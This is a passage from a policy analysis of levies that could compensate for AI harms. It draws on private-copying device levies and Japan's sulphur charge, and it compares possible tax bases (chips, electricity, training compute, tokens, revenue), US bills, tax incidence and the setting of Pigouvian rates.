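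In *Amazon v Austro-Mechana* (2013), one of Amazon's arguments was that it should not have to pay the half of the levy that Austrian law reserved for social and cultural institutions that supported artists. The Court of Justice allowed this collective form of compensation, provided that the institutions really benefited the people entitled to compensation and did not discriminate among them, for example against foreigners. The court also allowed countries to charge the levy on every sale and refund exempt buyers later, if charging only the right buyers was impractical and the refunds were easy enough to obtain.

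Spain tried to avoid the problem of exempt buyers. It abolished its device levy at the end of 2011 and paid rightholders from the state budget instead. EGEDA, a society of film and television producers, objected, and in 2016 the Court of Justice ruled against Spain because companies also pay taxes and the government could not ensure that only people who might make private copies bore the cost. Spain went back to charging devices the following year. The ruling did not forbid all payments from a state budget, and DIGITALEUROPE notes that Finland still compensates rightholders this way.

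The EU cases depended on the wording of a directive, so they would not bind a legislature designing an AI levy outside the EU. But a levy can also be struck down on constitutional grounds, as Australia's was. In 1989 its parliament required sellers of blank tapes to pay what it called a royalty to a collecting society. The tape manufacturers sued, and in 1993 the High Court held, by four votes to three, that the royalty was a tax, even though a private body would collect it. Australia's constitution requires a law that imposes a tax to deal only with taxation. Parliament had put this one in the copyright act, so the scheme was invalid.

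Much therefore depends on how national law classifies the charge. Von Lewinski dislikes the word "levy" because it suggests a tax. In her view, German authors have a legal claim to payment for the use of their work, and device makers are just the most practical people to collect it from. Victims of AI-assisted fraud have no similar claim against AI companies in general, so a court could more easily classify a levy on their behalf as a tax.

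### When people stop copying and keep buying phones

The base of a levy can become outdated when copying moves to devices the law does not cover, or when people keep buying covered devices long after they have stopped using them to copy.

The first problem is common where legislators named a particular technology. The 1992 US law covers only certain audio recording technologies. Canada still applies its levy to blank audio media, and in 2004 its Federal Court of Appeal refused to extend the levy to the memory inside music players. CISAC reports that revenue in Japan has fallen sharply for the same reason, and estimates that a levy on phones, tablets and computers there could raise €212.7 million a year.

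Germany wrote its law in more general terms, so the levy could spread from tape recorders to video recorders, disc burners and phones. But the levy was capped at 5 per cent of the factory price, so it shrank as cassette recorders became cheaper. Parliament responded in 1985 by extending the levy to blank tapes and fixing the rates in law.

General wording also leads to long disputes about whether the levy covers each new product. Across the EU, annual levy revenue rose from €173 million in 2001 to €568 million in 2004, then fell to €415 million in 2009. Kretschmer attributes the fall to the disappearance of blank tapes and discs and to legal challenges to levies on newer products. In 2010, phone levies worth about €192 million were in dispute in nine countries. Germany's levy on phones sold between 2004 and 2007 was litigated for years and settled only in June 2017. AI products and the companies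 that make them could disappear well before a dispute that long is resolved.

With cloud storage, the copy no longer has to be on the user's device. Austro-Mechana, an Austrian music society, wanted payment from Strato, a German company that rented out online storage. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that private copying includes copies on a cloud server, but it left governments free to charge only devices, provided that rightholders still received fair compensation. According to CISAC, the Netherlands accounts for cloud copying with a surcharge on phones, tablets and computers. This is easier than charging a foreign storage company, but people who never use the cloud pay it too.

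Streaming is a greater threat to the levy because subscribers have less reason to copy. Services such as Spotify let them download songs to play offline, and Dutch societies wanted the levy to cover these downloads. HP and Dell objected. On 16 April 2026 the Court of Justice held that such downloads are not private copies. Golunova (2026), in *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the private copying exception*, explains that the streaming service supplies the file and encrypts it so that it works only in the service's own app. The rightholder can charge for the download through a licence and keeps control of the music, so there is no harm for a levy to compensate. Courthouse News reports that the case has returned to the Dutch Supreme Court.

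The ruling may affect more than phones. *Streaming Without Copying*, a commentary on a Wolters Kluwer legal blog, points out that many set-top boxes also encrypt their recordings and delete them when the subscription ends. Several countries charge levies on these boxes, and manufacturers now have an argument against those levies.

In 2014 the Court of Justice had already excluded another large group of copies, ruling that the private copying exception does not cover copies from unlawful sources and that levies may not compensate for them. Many of the tracks in the Canadian survey came from unauthorised internet sources, and Poort and Quintais thought such downloads were the strongest remaining case for a levy, because nobody pays a higher price for a recording so that strangers can download it. The ruling left mainly copies of lawfully obtained music and films, for which Poort and Quintais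 considered the harm usually too small to justify a levy.

Phones sell whether or not anyone copies music onto them, so the levy can continue after the harm has ended. CISAC reports that revenue has been stable since 2017 and has fallen in real terms, which it presents as a reply to the complaint that levies keep growing without justification. But if copying is in decline, stable revenue suggests that the levy isn't tracking the harm. CISAC recommends reviewing tariffs every two to four years using evidence about copying. This would help only if the reviewers were willing to lower or abolish tariffs, and the people who receive the money have a strong incentive to resist that.

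### How much reaches authors

Some of the money goes on administration, but there are few reliable figures for how much. Von Lewinski rejects comparisons between countries because wages and rents differ, small collecting societies have higher overheads relative to their income, and some kinds of work take more effort to track. When money crosses a border, one society deducts a share for collecting it and another for distributing it. She argues that this may cost no more than having the second society collect abroad itself.

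The economist José Luis Ferreira reached a much less favourable estimate in a study HP commissioned. He calculated that European levies wasted 51 per cent of every euro collected. HP was a party to the Dutch streaming case and has an interest in a high figure. Kretschmer, who cites the study, warns that many reports in this field, on both sides, favour whoever paid for them.

Many countries also reserve part of the money for cultural and social purposes. In Kretschmer's comparison the share was 33 per cent in Denmark, 25 per cent in France, 20 per cent in Spain and Portugal, and nothing in the Netherlands. The French share came to just under €50 million in 2010. CISAC says that more than 20 countries now have laws of this kind, which pay for festivals, films, training and artists' pensions. Such spending avoids the problem of working out whose music people copied, but it weakens the claim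 that the levy repays a loss, because a grant may go to a festival for performers whom hardly anyone copies rather than to a songwriter whose work people copy heavily. The spending also gives the societies a good deal of discretion, which some have abused.

Individual authors can receive very little. Younison, an artists' group that campaigns against collecting societies' practices, examined the 2009 statements of six Belgian songwriters and producers. One, whose records had sold 650,000 copies, received €582 from the levy, and a producer with sales of 106,000 received €27. The levy made up at most 0.65 per cent of each author's copyright income, although it provided 4 per cent of the revenue of SABAM, the society that paid them. Six statements from a campaign group are weak evidence about authors in general, but they raise the question of who received the rest and support Kretschmer's view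 that the levy is unlikely to affect whether anyone writes music.

The collecting societies and their supporters reply that authors would do worse without them. Von Lewinski says that when a society divides the income from a given use, authors and performers together often get at least 50 to 70 per cent, which is more than most could get by bargaining alone with a publisher or record company. CISAC adds that levies are a main source of income for creators in some African countries. Both claims are compatible with the Belgian figures, since authors can receive a generous share as a group but very little individually. The societies have to divide a modest sum among a very large number of people, none of whom can show what they lost.

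## Choosing what to charge in AI: chips, electricity, tokens or revenue

Germany put a levy on tape recorders because people used them to make copies at home. Most AI use happens on somebody else's machine. When a tenant asks a chatbot to write a letter, the request goes to a data centre, where chips use electricity to run a model that a company trained earlier. The model produces its reply in tokens, and the company charges by the token, by subscription or not at all. A government could place a levy at any point along this path. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options ranging from a fee on data centres' water use to a tax on robotaxis.

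The table compares six possible bases. The last column is a judgement about which harm rises and falls most closely with each one.

| Base | Who would pay | How officials would measure it | What would escape | Harm it tracks best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer devices | Makers and importers of phones and laptops | Number sold | Devices bought abroad | None closely |
| AI chips | Chip importers or data-centre operators | Number or price of chips | Chips already installed or located abroad | Electronic waste |
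| Data-centre electricity | Data-centre operators | Utility meters | Data centres abroad; models on home and office machines | Higher power bills |
| Training compute | Model developers | Calculations per training run | Training abroad; all later use of the model | Catastrophic risk, roughly |
| Tokens | Companies that sell access to models | The companies' usage records | Training; models that users run themselves | Harms that grow with use, roughly |
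| Revenue | Companies that sell access to models | Company accounts | Free and in-house use; models that users run themselves | None closely, but it reflects ability to pay |

### Charging the hardware

A levy on phones and laptops would be the easiest to copy from existing law, but owning a device is a poor measure of AI use. A cheap phone can use the most capable models, because it only sends the request and displays the reply. Someone who never uses AI would pay as much as someone who uses it all day. But the levy would cover models that run on the user's own machine, whose use no AI company bills for. None of Ramzanali's 34 options is a charge on phones or laptops.

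A levy on data-centre chips would cover a company that trains models for its own use or runs a free model in its own server room. But it would be a one-off charge, the same for an idle chip as for one that runs all day. If next year's chip did twice the work for the same price, the levy per reply would halve. Legislators would also have to define an AI chip. The economist Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, asks whether a tax on computing would cover a graphics chip that renders a video game. He expects any definition to be either so narrow that companies relabel their computing to escape the tax or so broad that it covers everything with a processor.

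### Charging electricity and training

Utilities already meter electricity, so it is the easiest part of AI's operation to measure. Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon has introduced a bill that would tax data centres with more than one megawatt of capacity at one cent per kilowatt-hour. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Salinas expects the tax to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies a base of 176 billion kilowatt-hours. The operator would owe the tax whether its chips were training a model, serving customers or doing the company's own work. Faivre and Cen consider this coverage the main advantage of taxing electricity. The tax would also cover many activities unrelated to AI, such as video streaming.

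Salinas's tax would not cover what data centres add to power bills in the PJM region, where they raised the wholesale price of electricity by about one cent per kilowatt-hour for every customer. If data centres used a tenth of the region's power, a tax of one cent on each kilowatt-hour they used would bring in roughly a tenth of the extra cost to everyone else. Salinas wants to spend the money on other things, including affordable housing and hazardous-waste clean-up.

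Electricity use is a very poor proxy for fraud. If a chatbot reply takes a third of a watt-hour, a tax of one cent per kilowatt-hour would come to $1 for every 300,000 replies, which no scammer would notice. More efficient chips would lower the tax further without making the replies any less harmful.

A levy on training compute would charge developers for the calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs). The European Union's AI Act already uses this number to decide which models need closer scrutiny, so large developers have to estimate it. Training compute is a rough guide to catastrophic risk, since more computing has generally produced more capable models. However, the Tax Policy Center points out in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that the base shrinks as training becomes more efficient. A developer could owe less each year for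 an equally dangerous model. The levy would also stay the same however much the finished model was used.

Faivre and Cen consider a sales tax on data-centre computing, which would cover both training and use. Large companies could avoid it by building their own data centres instead of renting space. The state could close that gap by charging for each hour of computing, including in-house use, but it would then charge the same for an old chip as for a new one that did far more work.

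### How cloud companies would audit a token tax

Tokens are closer to what users do. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, define a token tax as a surcharge on the use of a model at the point of sale. An AI company would pay a percentage of its customers' token bills. The tax would go to the country where the company billed the customer, so Argentina or Greece could collect it without having any large AI companies or data centres.

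A levy on tokens is hard to check because only the AI company knows exactly how many its model processed. Many models produce hidden "reasoning" tokens before they answer. A company can also divide the same text into tokens in several ways, or secretly replace an expensive model with a cheaper one. Irwin and colleagues therefore want the cloud companies that rent out computing power to check the figures for the government, in up to three stages.

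The cloud company would compare the AI company's token count with its own logs. Cloud companies already record how much computing each customer uses and whether it is for training a model or running one. The law would require them to record tokens too, without exposing what users wrote. If the counts matched, the cloud company would tell the government how much tax was due.

If the cloud company could not verify the token count, the AI company would pay tax on the average for that type of model. An independent commission would publish and update these averages, with separate ones for different languages because the same sentence can take more tokens in one language than in another. If a company reported an unverified 200 tokens per reply for a model that normally used 500, it would owe tax on 500, and the auditor would only need to confirm which model had run.

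As a last resort, the AI company would have to show outside auditors how its model generated the text, so that they could count the tokens themselves. Companies would resist this because it could expose trade secrets.

Only the last stage would work today. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the technical problems of the other two are unsolved and propose research on both, so their rating of the token tax as highly auditable is a forecast. The scheme also relies on the cloud company being independent of the model developer, but some companies, such as Google, build models and run them in their own data centres. Irwin and colleagues would apply the same rules to these companies, which would then check their own tax returns.

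The audit would also miss a company that downloads a free model and runs it on its own machines. This gap matters especially for fraud, because criminals have good reason to avoid services that keep records. Irwin and colleagues suggest looking into an international register of advanced chips, and into hardware that can certify how its owner has used it. Both would be large undertakings for a tax.

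Much of this auditing may be unnecessary. A tax of 10 per cent on token bills is a tax on sales, and tax authorities already know how to check a company's sales against its invoices. They would need a token count only where invoices don't reflect use, as with flat-rate subscriptions, free services and use by the company's own staff.

Irwin and colleagues prefer taxing tokens to taxing FLOPs because tokens track the value of the work more closely. If a developer halves the computing needed to write the code for a website, the FLOP tax on that work also halves, while the token tax stays the same. But a fixed charge per token would also raise half as much from the same text if a company changed its system so that each token held twice as much text.

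### Charging revenue

A levy on revenue avoids the problem of defining a token, and companies already record their revenue. It would also reach loss-making companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which, as Ramzanali notes, pay no federal corporate income tax. A 3 per cent levy on about $30 billion of AI revenue would raise about as much as the $893 million in AI-related losses that people reported to the FBI in 2025.

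The hard part is deciding which revenue comes from AI. A software company may add an assistant to its office programs without charging separately, or fund a free chatbot with advertisements. Faivre and Cen suggest relying on companies' own marketing. If a company advertised an AI product, the state could tax all of its data-centre activity, and a similar rule could apply to its revenue. This would give companies a reason not to exaggerate how much AI their products contain, though some might stop mentioning AI.

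Revenue does not distinguish between safe and dangerous products, so it suits a levy that compensates victims better than one meant to prevent harm.

### The proposals and where they stand

The most detailed proposal in the US Congress combines tokens and revenue. Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) on 6 August. Large AI companies would pay either 2 per cent of the value of their tokens or 3 per cent of their revenue from AI services, whichever was higher. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, reports that these rates would apply while unemployment was 5 per cent or less and would increase as unemployment rose above that level. The money would create jobs in areas such as house building and child care.

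Casar told the New York Times, in an interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog, that the bill has a second tax base because companies might try to avoid a token tax by changing what they call a token. The token base might also cover in-house use, depending on the bill's wording. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), a statement from Casar's office, refers to tokens that companies sell, while *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary of the bill by the tracking service PRIA, refers to tokens that they process.

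If the summary is right, a company that processed tokens worth $1 billion, sold half of them and used the rest itself would pay the larger of a $20 million token tax and a $15 million revenue tax. If it sold $800 million worth, it would instead pay the revenue tax, which would rise to $24 million. Companies would pay the token tax only if they sold less than two-thirds of the tokens they processed.

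Two features of the bill look hard to defend. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without paying its developer, so the bill would tax the company that uses the model, but only if it does so to cut workforce costs. Officials would then have to work out why a company's workforce costs had fallen, and a blanket levy should avoid such questions about causes. The bill also links the tax to unemployment, so a banking crisis could raise the tax on AI even if AI had put nobody out of work.

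The House sent the bill to two committees. By late August it had gained one more co-sponsor, and PRIA recorded no votes. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first. Democrats have won control of both chambers for the next Congress, which the Tax Foundation, in *Should We Tax Artificial Intelligence?*, expects to raise new tax issues. Casar could reintroduce the bill, though President Trump could veto it.

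Other proposals use different tax bases. In September, Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced a bill that would tax AI use, measured by the data that models generate, as well as digital advertising and AI companies' excess profits. The bill had no co-sponsors at the time, according to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026). In August, Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon published a white paper proposing a tax on the gross receipts of US data-centre operators. He planned to follow it with a discussion draft in the autumn, Leddy reports.

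Senator Elizabeth Warren of Massachusetts proposed an excise tax on the energy that data centres use. According to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief, her op-ed in Time starts from this tax and leaves room for "bigger and bolder proposals". The revenue would help pay for health care, education and unemployment insurance, according to an extract in Common Dreams. In September, Osmonbekov still wrote that Warren had called for the tax, while several of her colleagues had introduced bills.

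Virginia has gone further than Congress. Faivre and Cen report that its lawmakers approved what appears to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Opponents of AI taxes are also active in the states. ALEC's model law for state legislators, *The Artificial Intelligence Tax Non-Discrimination Act*, defines a tax as discriminatory if it applies to AI products but not to equivalent software.

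Some people in the technology industry support a levy. In 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that the government take 3 per cent of the revenue from model use and redistribute it. He called this a "reasonable solution to the problem", though it was against his own economic interest. It remains a suggestion, and Anthropic did not answer when Osmonbekov asked whether it supported the proposed AI taxes. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, argued for a 10 per cent surcharge on token bills. The AI Daily Brief notes that this rate is close to what employers pay in payroll taxes.

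Tom Steyer proposed a token charge in his campaign for governor of California. Large AI companies would pay "a fraction of a cent" for each unit of data they process, and the money would go into a sovereign wealth fund. As of May 2026 he had not said what fraction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). His campaign said the charge would apply to large-scale corporate use, not to consumers. A governor could not impose it alone, because California requires two-thirds of each legislative chamber to approve a tax increase.

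A charge of a fraction of a cent per token can be many times the token's price. If a model costs $10 per million tokens, each token costs a thousandth of a cent, so a charge of a tenth of a cent would be 100 times the price. Mallory McMorrow, a Senate candidate in Michigan, used similar fraction-of-a-cent wording for what she called a "modest fee". Charging a percentage of the bill would avoid this mistake and adjust automatically as token prices changed.

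### Moving away and passing it on

A levy on chips, electricity or training applies where the machines are, so companies can avoid it by putting them elsewhere. ITIF's *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake*, a commentary from a technology think tank, points out that companies are already looking at sites in Brazil and Mexico. But the incentive to move depends on the size of the charge. Suppose electricity costs a data centre eight cents per kilowatt-hour and makes up a tenth of its total costs. Salinas's one-cent tax would raise those total costs by 1.25 per cent. That might push a new data centre across a state border if only one state had the tax, but it is a weak reason to leave the country.

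Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, worries that blocking data centres would send the business overseas. But Leddy also quotes him predicting that companies will build in the United States without the subsidies they now receive. If demand is that strong, a small tax probably wouldn't drive many of them away.

A levy on sales applies where the customer is, so a company can't avoid it by moving its data centre. Faivre and Cen note that governments outside the United States already tax digital services this way and have the seller collect the money at checkout. American pressure may be the greater obstacle for smaller countries. When European countries taxed digital services, the United States threatened them with retaliatory tariffs. Irwin and colleagues suggest that groups of countries adopt a token tax together, since a large market is harder to threaten.

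The ease with which companies can move or change their output also affects incidence, meaning who bears the cost once prices and wages have adjusted. Economists measure this responsiveness by elasticity, the percentage change in quantity when the price changes by 1 per cent. For a small tax in a competitive market,

buyers' share = supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity),

with both elasticities as positive numbers. If the supply elasticity is 3 and the demand elasticity is 1, buyers bear 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 75 per cent. A levy of $1 then raises the price by 75 cents and leaves sellers with 25 cents less.

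The formula works because the amount buyers want must still equal the amount sellers offer. Buyers have an elasticity of 1 and bear 75 cents, while sellers have an elasticity of 3 and bear 25 cents, so both reduce the quantity by the same amount. The result is the same whether the law charges the buyer or the seller.

These elasticities are illustrative, and the real ones probably change over time. During a chip shortage, AI companies can't expand quickly, so the supply elasticity might be only 0.5, and buyers would bear a third of the levy. Once companies can build freely, or move abroad, supply becomes more elastic and buyers bear more. A few large sellers with market power may pass on more or less than the formula predicts. Irwin and colleagues list the effect of a token tax on prices among the questions that still need research.

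If the elasticity of supply is 3 and the elasticity of demand is 1, Casar's 2 per cent token tax would raise prices by about 1.5 per cent and reduce AI use by about the same proportion. That would hardly affect an employer's decision about whether to replace a clerk with AI, so at its starting rate the tax would mainly raise money. Casar also wants it to slow AI down, but the Tax Policy Center says these goals conflict, because a tax that greatly reduces AI use leaves little to tax.

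### The objection to taxing an input

Many of the buyers are businesses that use AI to make something else. Economists' general argument against taxing their AI purchases comes from Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees's *Optimal Taxation and Public Production* (1971). They showed that, under certain conditions, a government should raise revenue without distorting how businesses produce things, so it should tax final consumption rather than inputs.

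Suppose a company can process an insurance claim with $100 of AI or with $108 of other resources. A 10 per cent tax on AI raises the cost of the first method to $110, so the company switches to the second. Society uses an extra $8 of resources, and the government collects nothing. If the government taxed the insurance policy instead, the company would still save money by using AI.

Albrecht applies this argument to computing, which is an input to many things, such as drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection. He adds that the cost of a compute tax would build up along the supply chain, like a tariff on car parts. That is a problem if the tax applies every time one business sells to another, but a charge that applied only once would do less damage. If computing made up a fifth of a product's cost, a one-time 10 per cent tax on computing would add about 2 per cent to that cost.

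Albrecht also argues that a tax on data centres would reduce wages, because investors can put their money elsewhere, which would leave workers with less equipment and make them less productive. This matters for any levy that aims to help workers. How much wages would fall depends on whether AI mostly assists workers or replaces them, and economists disagree about that.

Casar answers the objection by saying that AI sales would grow as AI replaced workers, so the money would arrive when people needed it, whereas corporate profits might have nothing to do with AI. His argument is a good reason to expect the tax to keep pace with the problem, but it does not address the waste in the insurance example.

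Korinek and Lockwood offer a fuller reply. Critics of a compute tax often quote Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, who compare it to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution". The Reason Foundation, in *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer*, uses the comparison and says that governments would probably measure such a tax in tokens. But Korinek and Lockwood treat a token tax differently from a tax on computing equipment. They support taxing tokens when consumers are the final users, as long as businesses are exempt. (Korinek is an unpaid adviser to Anthropic, which had no input into the analysis.)

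Albrecht replies that a token tax with a business exemption is just a sales tax on consumer AI services. He is right, which leaves a narrower disagreement over whether AI services need their own tax. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation told Bloomberg Government that countries should instead extend their existing value-added taxes to digital services that those taxes do not yet cover.

In the working paper behind their article, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) describe several situations in which a government might go beyond taxing consumers. If it can't tax consumption enough, for example, a tax on computing becomes a second-best way to raise money. This may apply to the United States, which has no national sales or value-added tax and little political support for one.

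A government can also tax rents, which are returns above what a company needs to make an investment worthwhile. If a chip maker can charge far more than its costs because it has few rivals, taxing the excess need not reduce production. In practice, such rents are hard to distinguish from the reward for a risky investment that succeeded.

Another exception applies where it is costly to help displaced workers through taxes and benefits. A tax on labour-replacing technology can then encourage companies to develop tools that assist workers instead. Korinek and Lockwood take this argument from a paper by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz. The argument would no longer hold once human labour had lost most of its economic value, because there would be little valuable work left for new tools to assist.

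Their last case is a hypothetical economy in which AI systems own most of the capital and reinvest what they produce, so little reaches human consumers. A consumption tax would then raise little, and the government would have to tax the AI systems' capital directly. In their simplest model, the best annual rate is 1 − *β*, where *β* is the weight people give to next year's well-being compared with this year's. If *β* is 0.96, the rate is 4 per cent. More patient people would choose a lower rate and let the capital grow.

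Irwin and colleagues adopt the business exemption from Korinek and Lockwood, but they also present the token tax as a kind of robot tax, which would remove the tax advantage of replacing workers with machines. These positions conflict, because companies that replace their staff with AI are business users, and the exemption would leave that advantage in place. Steyer's plan would do the opposite, charging corporate users and sparing consumers. A government that wants to slow the replacement of workers has to tax business use and accept some of the waste that Diamond and Mirrlees warned about.

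Diamond and Mirrlees studied how to raise revenue, and their result does not rule out a corrective tax. If a data centre raises its neighbours' costs or pollutes their air, a charge that reflects the damage makes production less wasteful, even if the charge falls on an input such as electricity. Albrecht accepts corrective taxes in principle but suspects that computing brings wider benefits, such as inventions that build on it, so the right tax might be a subsidy. This is an argument against taxing computing as a whole, but a weaker one against charging for a particular harm, such as the emissions from a data centre's gas turbines.

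The objection does apply to a levy that only raises money for victims, such as one that compensates people who have lost savings to voice-cloning scams. Charging only consumer subscriptions would meet the objection, but the rate would have to be higher, and the state would need a way to tell consumers from businesses, as it does with buyers of phones under the copying levies. Suppose AI companies earn $30 billion a year from customers in the taxing country, two-thirds of it from businesses. A 3 per cent levy on all customers would raise $900 million. Raising the same amount from consumers alone would require a 9 per cent levy.

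## Setting the rate: what pollution taxes show

After choosing a tax base, a government has to set a rate. The AI proposals mostly use small round numbers, such as Casar's 2 per cent of token value or Salinas's one cent per kilowatt-hour. The theory of pollution taxes is more developed, and governments have used them for more than 50 years.

### Pigou's rule

The standard rule is that the tax rate should equal the harm done by one more unit of the activity. It is named after the British economist Arthur Pigou, who made the case for taxing harmful activities in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920).

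Suppose factories emit *q* tonnes of a pollutant. Let *B*(*q*) be the money they save by not cleaning up those tonnes, and *H*(*q*) the harm to their neighbours. Society does best when *B*(*q*) − *H*(*q*) is as large as possible. At that point, one more tonne would save the factories exactly as much as it would cost the neighbours:

*B*′(*q*) = *H*′(*q*),

where the prime mark means the change from one more tonne. Factories that pay nothing keep emitting until another tonne saves them nothing. If they pay a tax of *t* per tonne, they stop when *B*′(*q*) = *t*. The tax therefore leads them to the best level of emissions if *t* equals *H*′(*q*) at that level.

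In an invented example, factories emit *q* tonnes of pollution, which does *q*² dollars of harm in total. Emitting one more tonne saves the factories 120 − *q* dollars and adds about 2*q* dollars of harm. Without a tax, they emit 120 tonnes. The best level is 40 tonnes, where another tonne saves $80 and does $80 of harm, so the best tax is $80 per tonne. The factories then clean up every tonne that costs less than $80 to clean and pay the tax on the rest.

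### One rate for unequal harms

Pigou's rule works neatly when every unit does the same harm, as a tonne of a given pollutant roughly does. Shavell's answer for unequal harms was to charge the average, but that holds only if every kind of user responds to the charge in the same way. Diamond (1973), in *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing*, worked out the best single rate when they respond differently. It is a weighted average of the harms:

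*t* = (*r*₁*h*₁ + *r*₂*h*₂ + …) ÷ (*r*₁ + *r*₂ + …),

where *h* is the harm per unit of each use and *r* is the number of units people give up when the price rises by $1.

Suppose a harmless use has a response of 8, and a use that does $10 of harm has a response of 2. The best rate is (8 × $0 + 2 × $10) ÷ (8 + 2), or $2. This rate overcharges the harmless use by $2 and undercharges the harmful one by $8.

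The best rate is $2 because raising it slightly further would bring no net benefit. For every two harmful uses that people gave up, they would also give up eight harmless ones. At a rate of $2, people value each use they would give up at $2 more than it costs to provide, so losing eight harmless uses would cost society $16. Losing two harmful uses would avoid $20 of harm but sacrifice $4 of value, a gain of $16 that only offsets the loss.

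A single rate can lose most of the possible benefit. If users respond the same way to each added dollar of the charge, a $10 charge on the harmful use alone would make society $100 better off, while the uniform $2 charge would make it only $20 better off.

Studies of driving have found losses almost as large. Knittel and Sandler (2018), in *The Welfare Impact of Second-Best Uniform-Pigouvian Taxation*, studied petrol taxes as a way to reduce air pollution. Cars differ in how much they pollute per gallon, and drivers differ in how they respond to the price. The best uniform tax removed less than a third of the economic loss from the pollution. Tarduno, in *For Whom the Bridge Tolls*, used Californian toll data to model congestion charges in three US cities and found that the best peak charge would achieve only 30 to 40 per cent of the gain from ideal pricing. Part of the shortfall arises because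 some drivers switch to routes or times without a charge. This switching also makes the best charge lower than the harm a trip does. AI users could likewise switch from a taxed service to a model on their own machine.

A uniform AI levy would probably do worse than these taxes. Every petrol car pollutes to some extent, while most uses of AI do no harm of the kind a fund would compensate. The harmful users may also be the least sensitive to price. In the invented voice-cloning example, a levy of two cents a minute repaid every victim but was far too small to deter fraudsters. If only honest users respond to the levy, Diamond's formula gives a best rate of zero.

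The formula also assumes that each person's use depends only on the price. *Consumption externalities and Imperfect Competitive Pricing* (Struyven 2012), a set of notes for an MIT course, presents Diamond's example of two drivers who get in each other's way. One responds to the price and the other to congestion. A toll drives the first off the road, and the second then takes up the space, causing more congestion for the first. The best toll in this example is zero, even though both drivers do harm.

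### Why the best deterrent seldom pays the claims

A fund needs enough money to pay its claims, so it sets its rate by dividing total claims by the number of units. Pigou's rule sets the rate at the harm from one more unit, which can be higher or lower than that average. The earlier factory example shows how far the two can differ.

| How the state sets the rate | Rate per tonne | Tonnes emitted | Claims | Revenue |
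|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pigou's rule | $80 | 40 | $1,600 | $3,200 |
| Just enough to pay for current harm | $60 | 60 | $3,600 | $3,600 |
| Just enough to pay for current harm and $1,750 of old claims | $85 | 35 | $2,975 | $2,975 |

Pigou's rate raises twice what the victims are owed, because each extra tonne does more harm than the one before and the factories pay, on every tonne, the harm done by the final one. The state could use the surplus to cut other taxes. If it instead lowered the rate until revenue just covered what the victims are owed, the factories would emit 50% more.

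Old claims have the opposite effect. People may still be ill from pollution emitted years ago, and today's rate has to rise to compensate them even though today's emissions didn't make them ill. In this example, if the old claims came to more than $1,800, no rate would cover everything, because a higher rate would reduce emissions so much that revenue would fall short.

For voice cloning, the gap is simpler. The best rate for deterrence is zero, but the victims need two cents a minute.

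### Japan's charge on sulphur

Japan has tried using a national pollution charge to pay victims. Residents of the city of Yokkaichi began to have breathing problems soon after a petrochemical complex opened there in 1959. Osaka (2009), in *Reevaluating the Role of the Tort Liability System in Japan*, recounts how nine asthma patients sued six companies in 1967. Nobody could prove that smoke had made a particular patient ill, or which company's smoke was responsible. In 1972 the court accepted evidence from studies of the local population and ordered the companies to pay 86 million yen between them. Another 140 patients then negotiated a settlement.

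Parliament passed a compensation law the following year so that other victims would not have to sue. The government designated areas with severe air pollution and high rates of respiratory disease, 41 of them by the 1980s. The law covered chronic bronchitis, bronchial asthma, asthmatic bronchitis, emphysema and their after-effects. Patients qualified if they had one of these diseases and had lived in a designated area, or regularly spent enough of the day there, for a minimum period.

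Japan's *Act on Compensation for Pollution-related Health Damage* (1973, Japanese Law Translation) requires the prefectural governor to ask a medical board whether an applicant has the disease. If so, and if the applicant meets the residence rule, the governor certifies that air pollution caused it. The injury tables of vaccine funds presume causation in a similar way. Certified patients receive medical care and, depending on their condition, a disability pension, and their families can receive payments after the patient's death.

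Factories and power stations paid 80 per cent of the cost through a charge on their sulphur oxide emissions. The other 20 per cent came from a tax on vehicles. Matsuno and Ueta (1999), in *A Socio-Economic Evaluation of the SOx-charge in Japan*, give the formula for the charge in simplified form:

rate = expected compensation this year ÷ national emissions last year.

The government decided how much money it needed and then divided that amount among 8,000 to 9,000 sites. A factory did not know how much it would pay for a tonne of sulphur until after emitting it. Factories in designated areas paid on average nine times as much per unit as factories elsewhere.

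Under this formula, the rate rises as pollution falls. If compensation stays the same and emissions halve, the rate doubles. In Japan, compensation also grew. According to Osaka's figures, the number of certified patients rose from 53,414 in 1976 to 98,694 in 1986, while sulphur emissions fell. By 1987, according to Matsuno and Ueta, the charge in designated areas ranged from 741 to 1,877 yen per kilogram of sulphur dioxide. Sweden's sulphur tax, one of the highest outside Japan, was equivalent to 339 yen in 1991, and an American permit to emit a kilogram cost about 17 yen in 1994.

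Matsuno and Ueta think the Japanese rate probably exceeded Pigou's, because current emitters were paying for damage from earlier years and from other pollutants. Nitrogen oxides, for example, may also have harmed people's lungs, but the charge did not apply to them. A factory that had cleaned up could therefore face a rising rate because of patients it had done little to harm.

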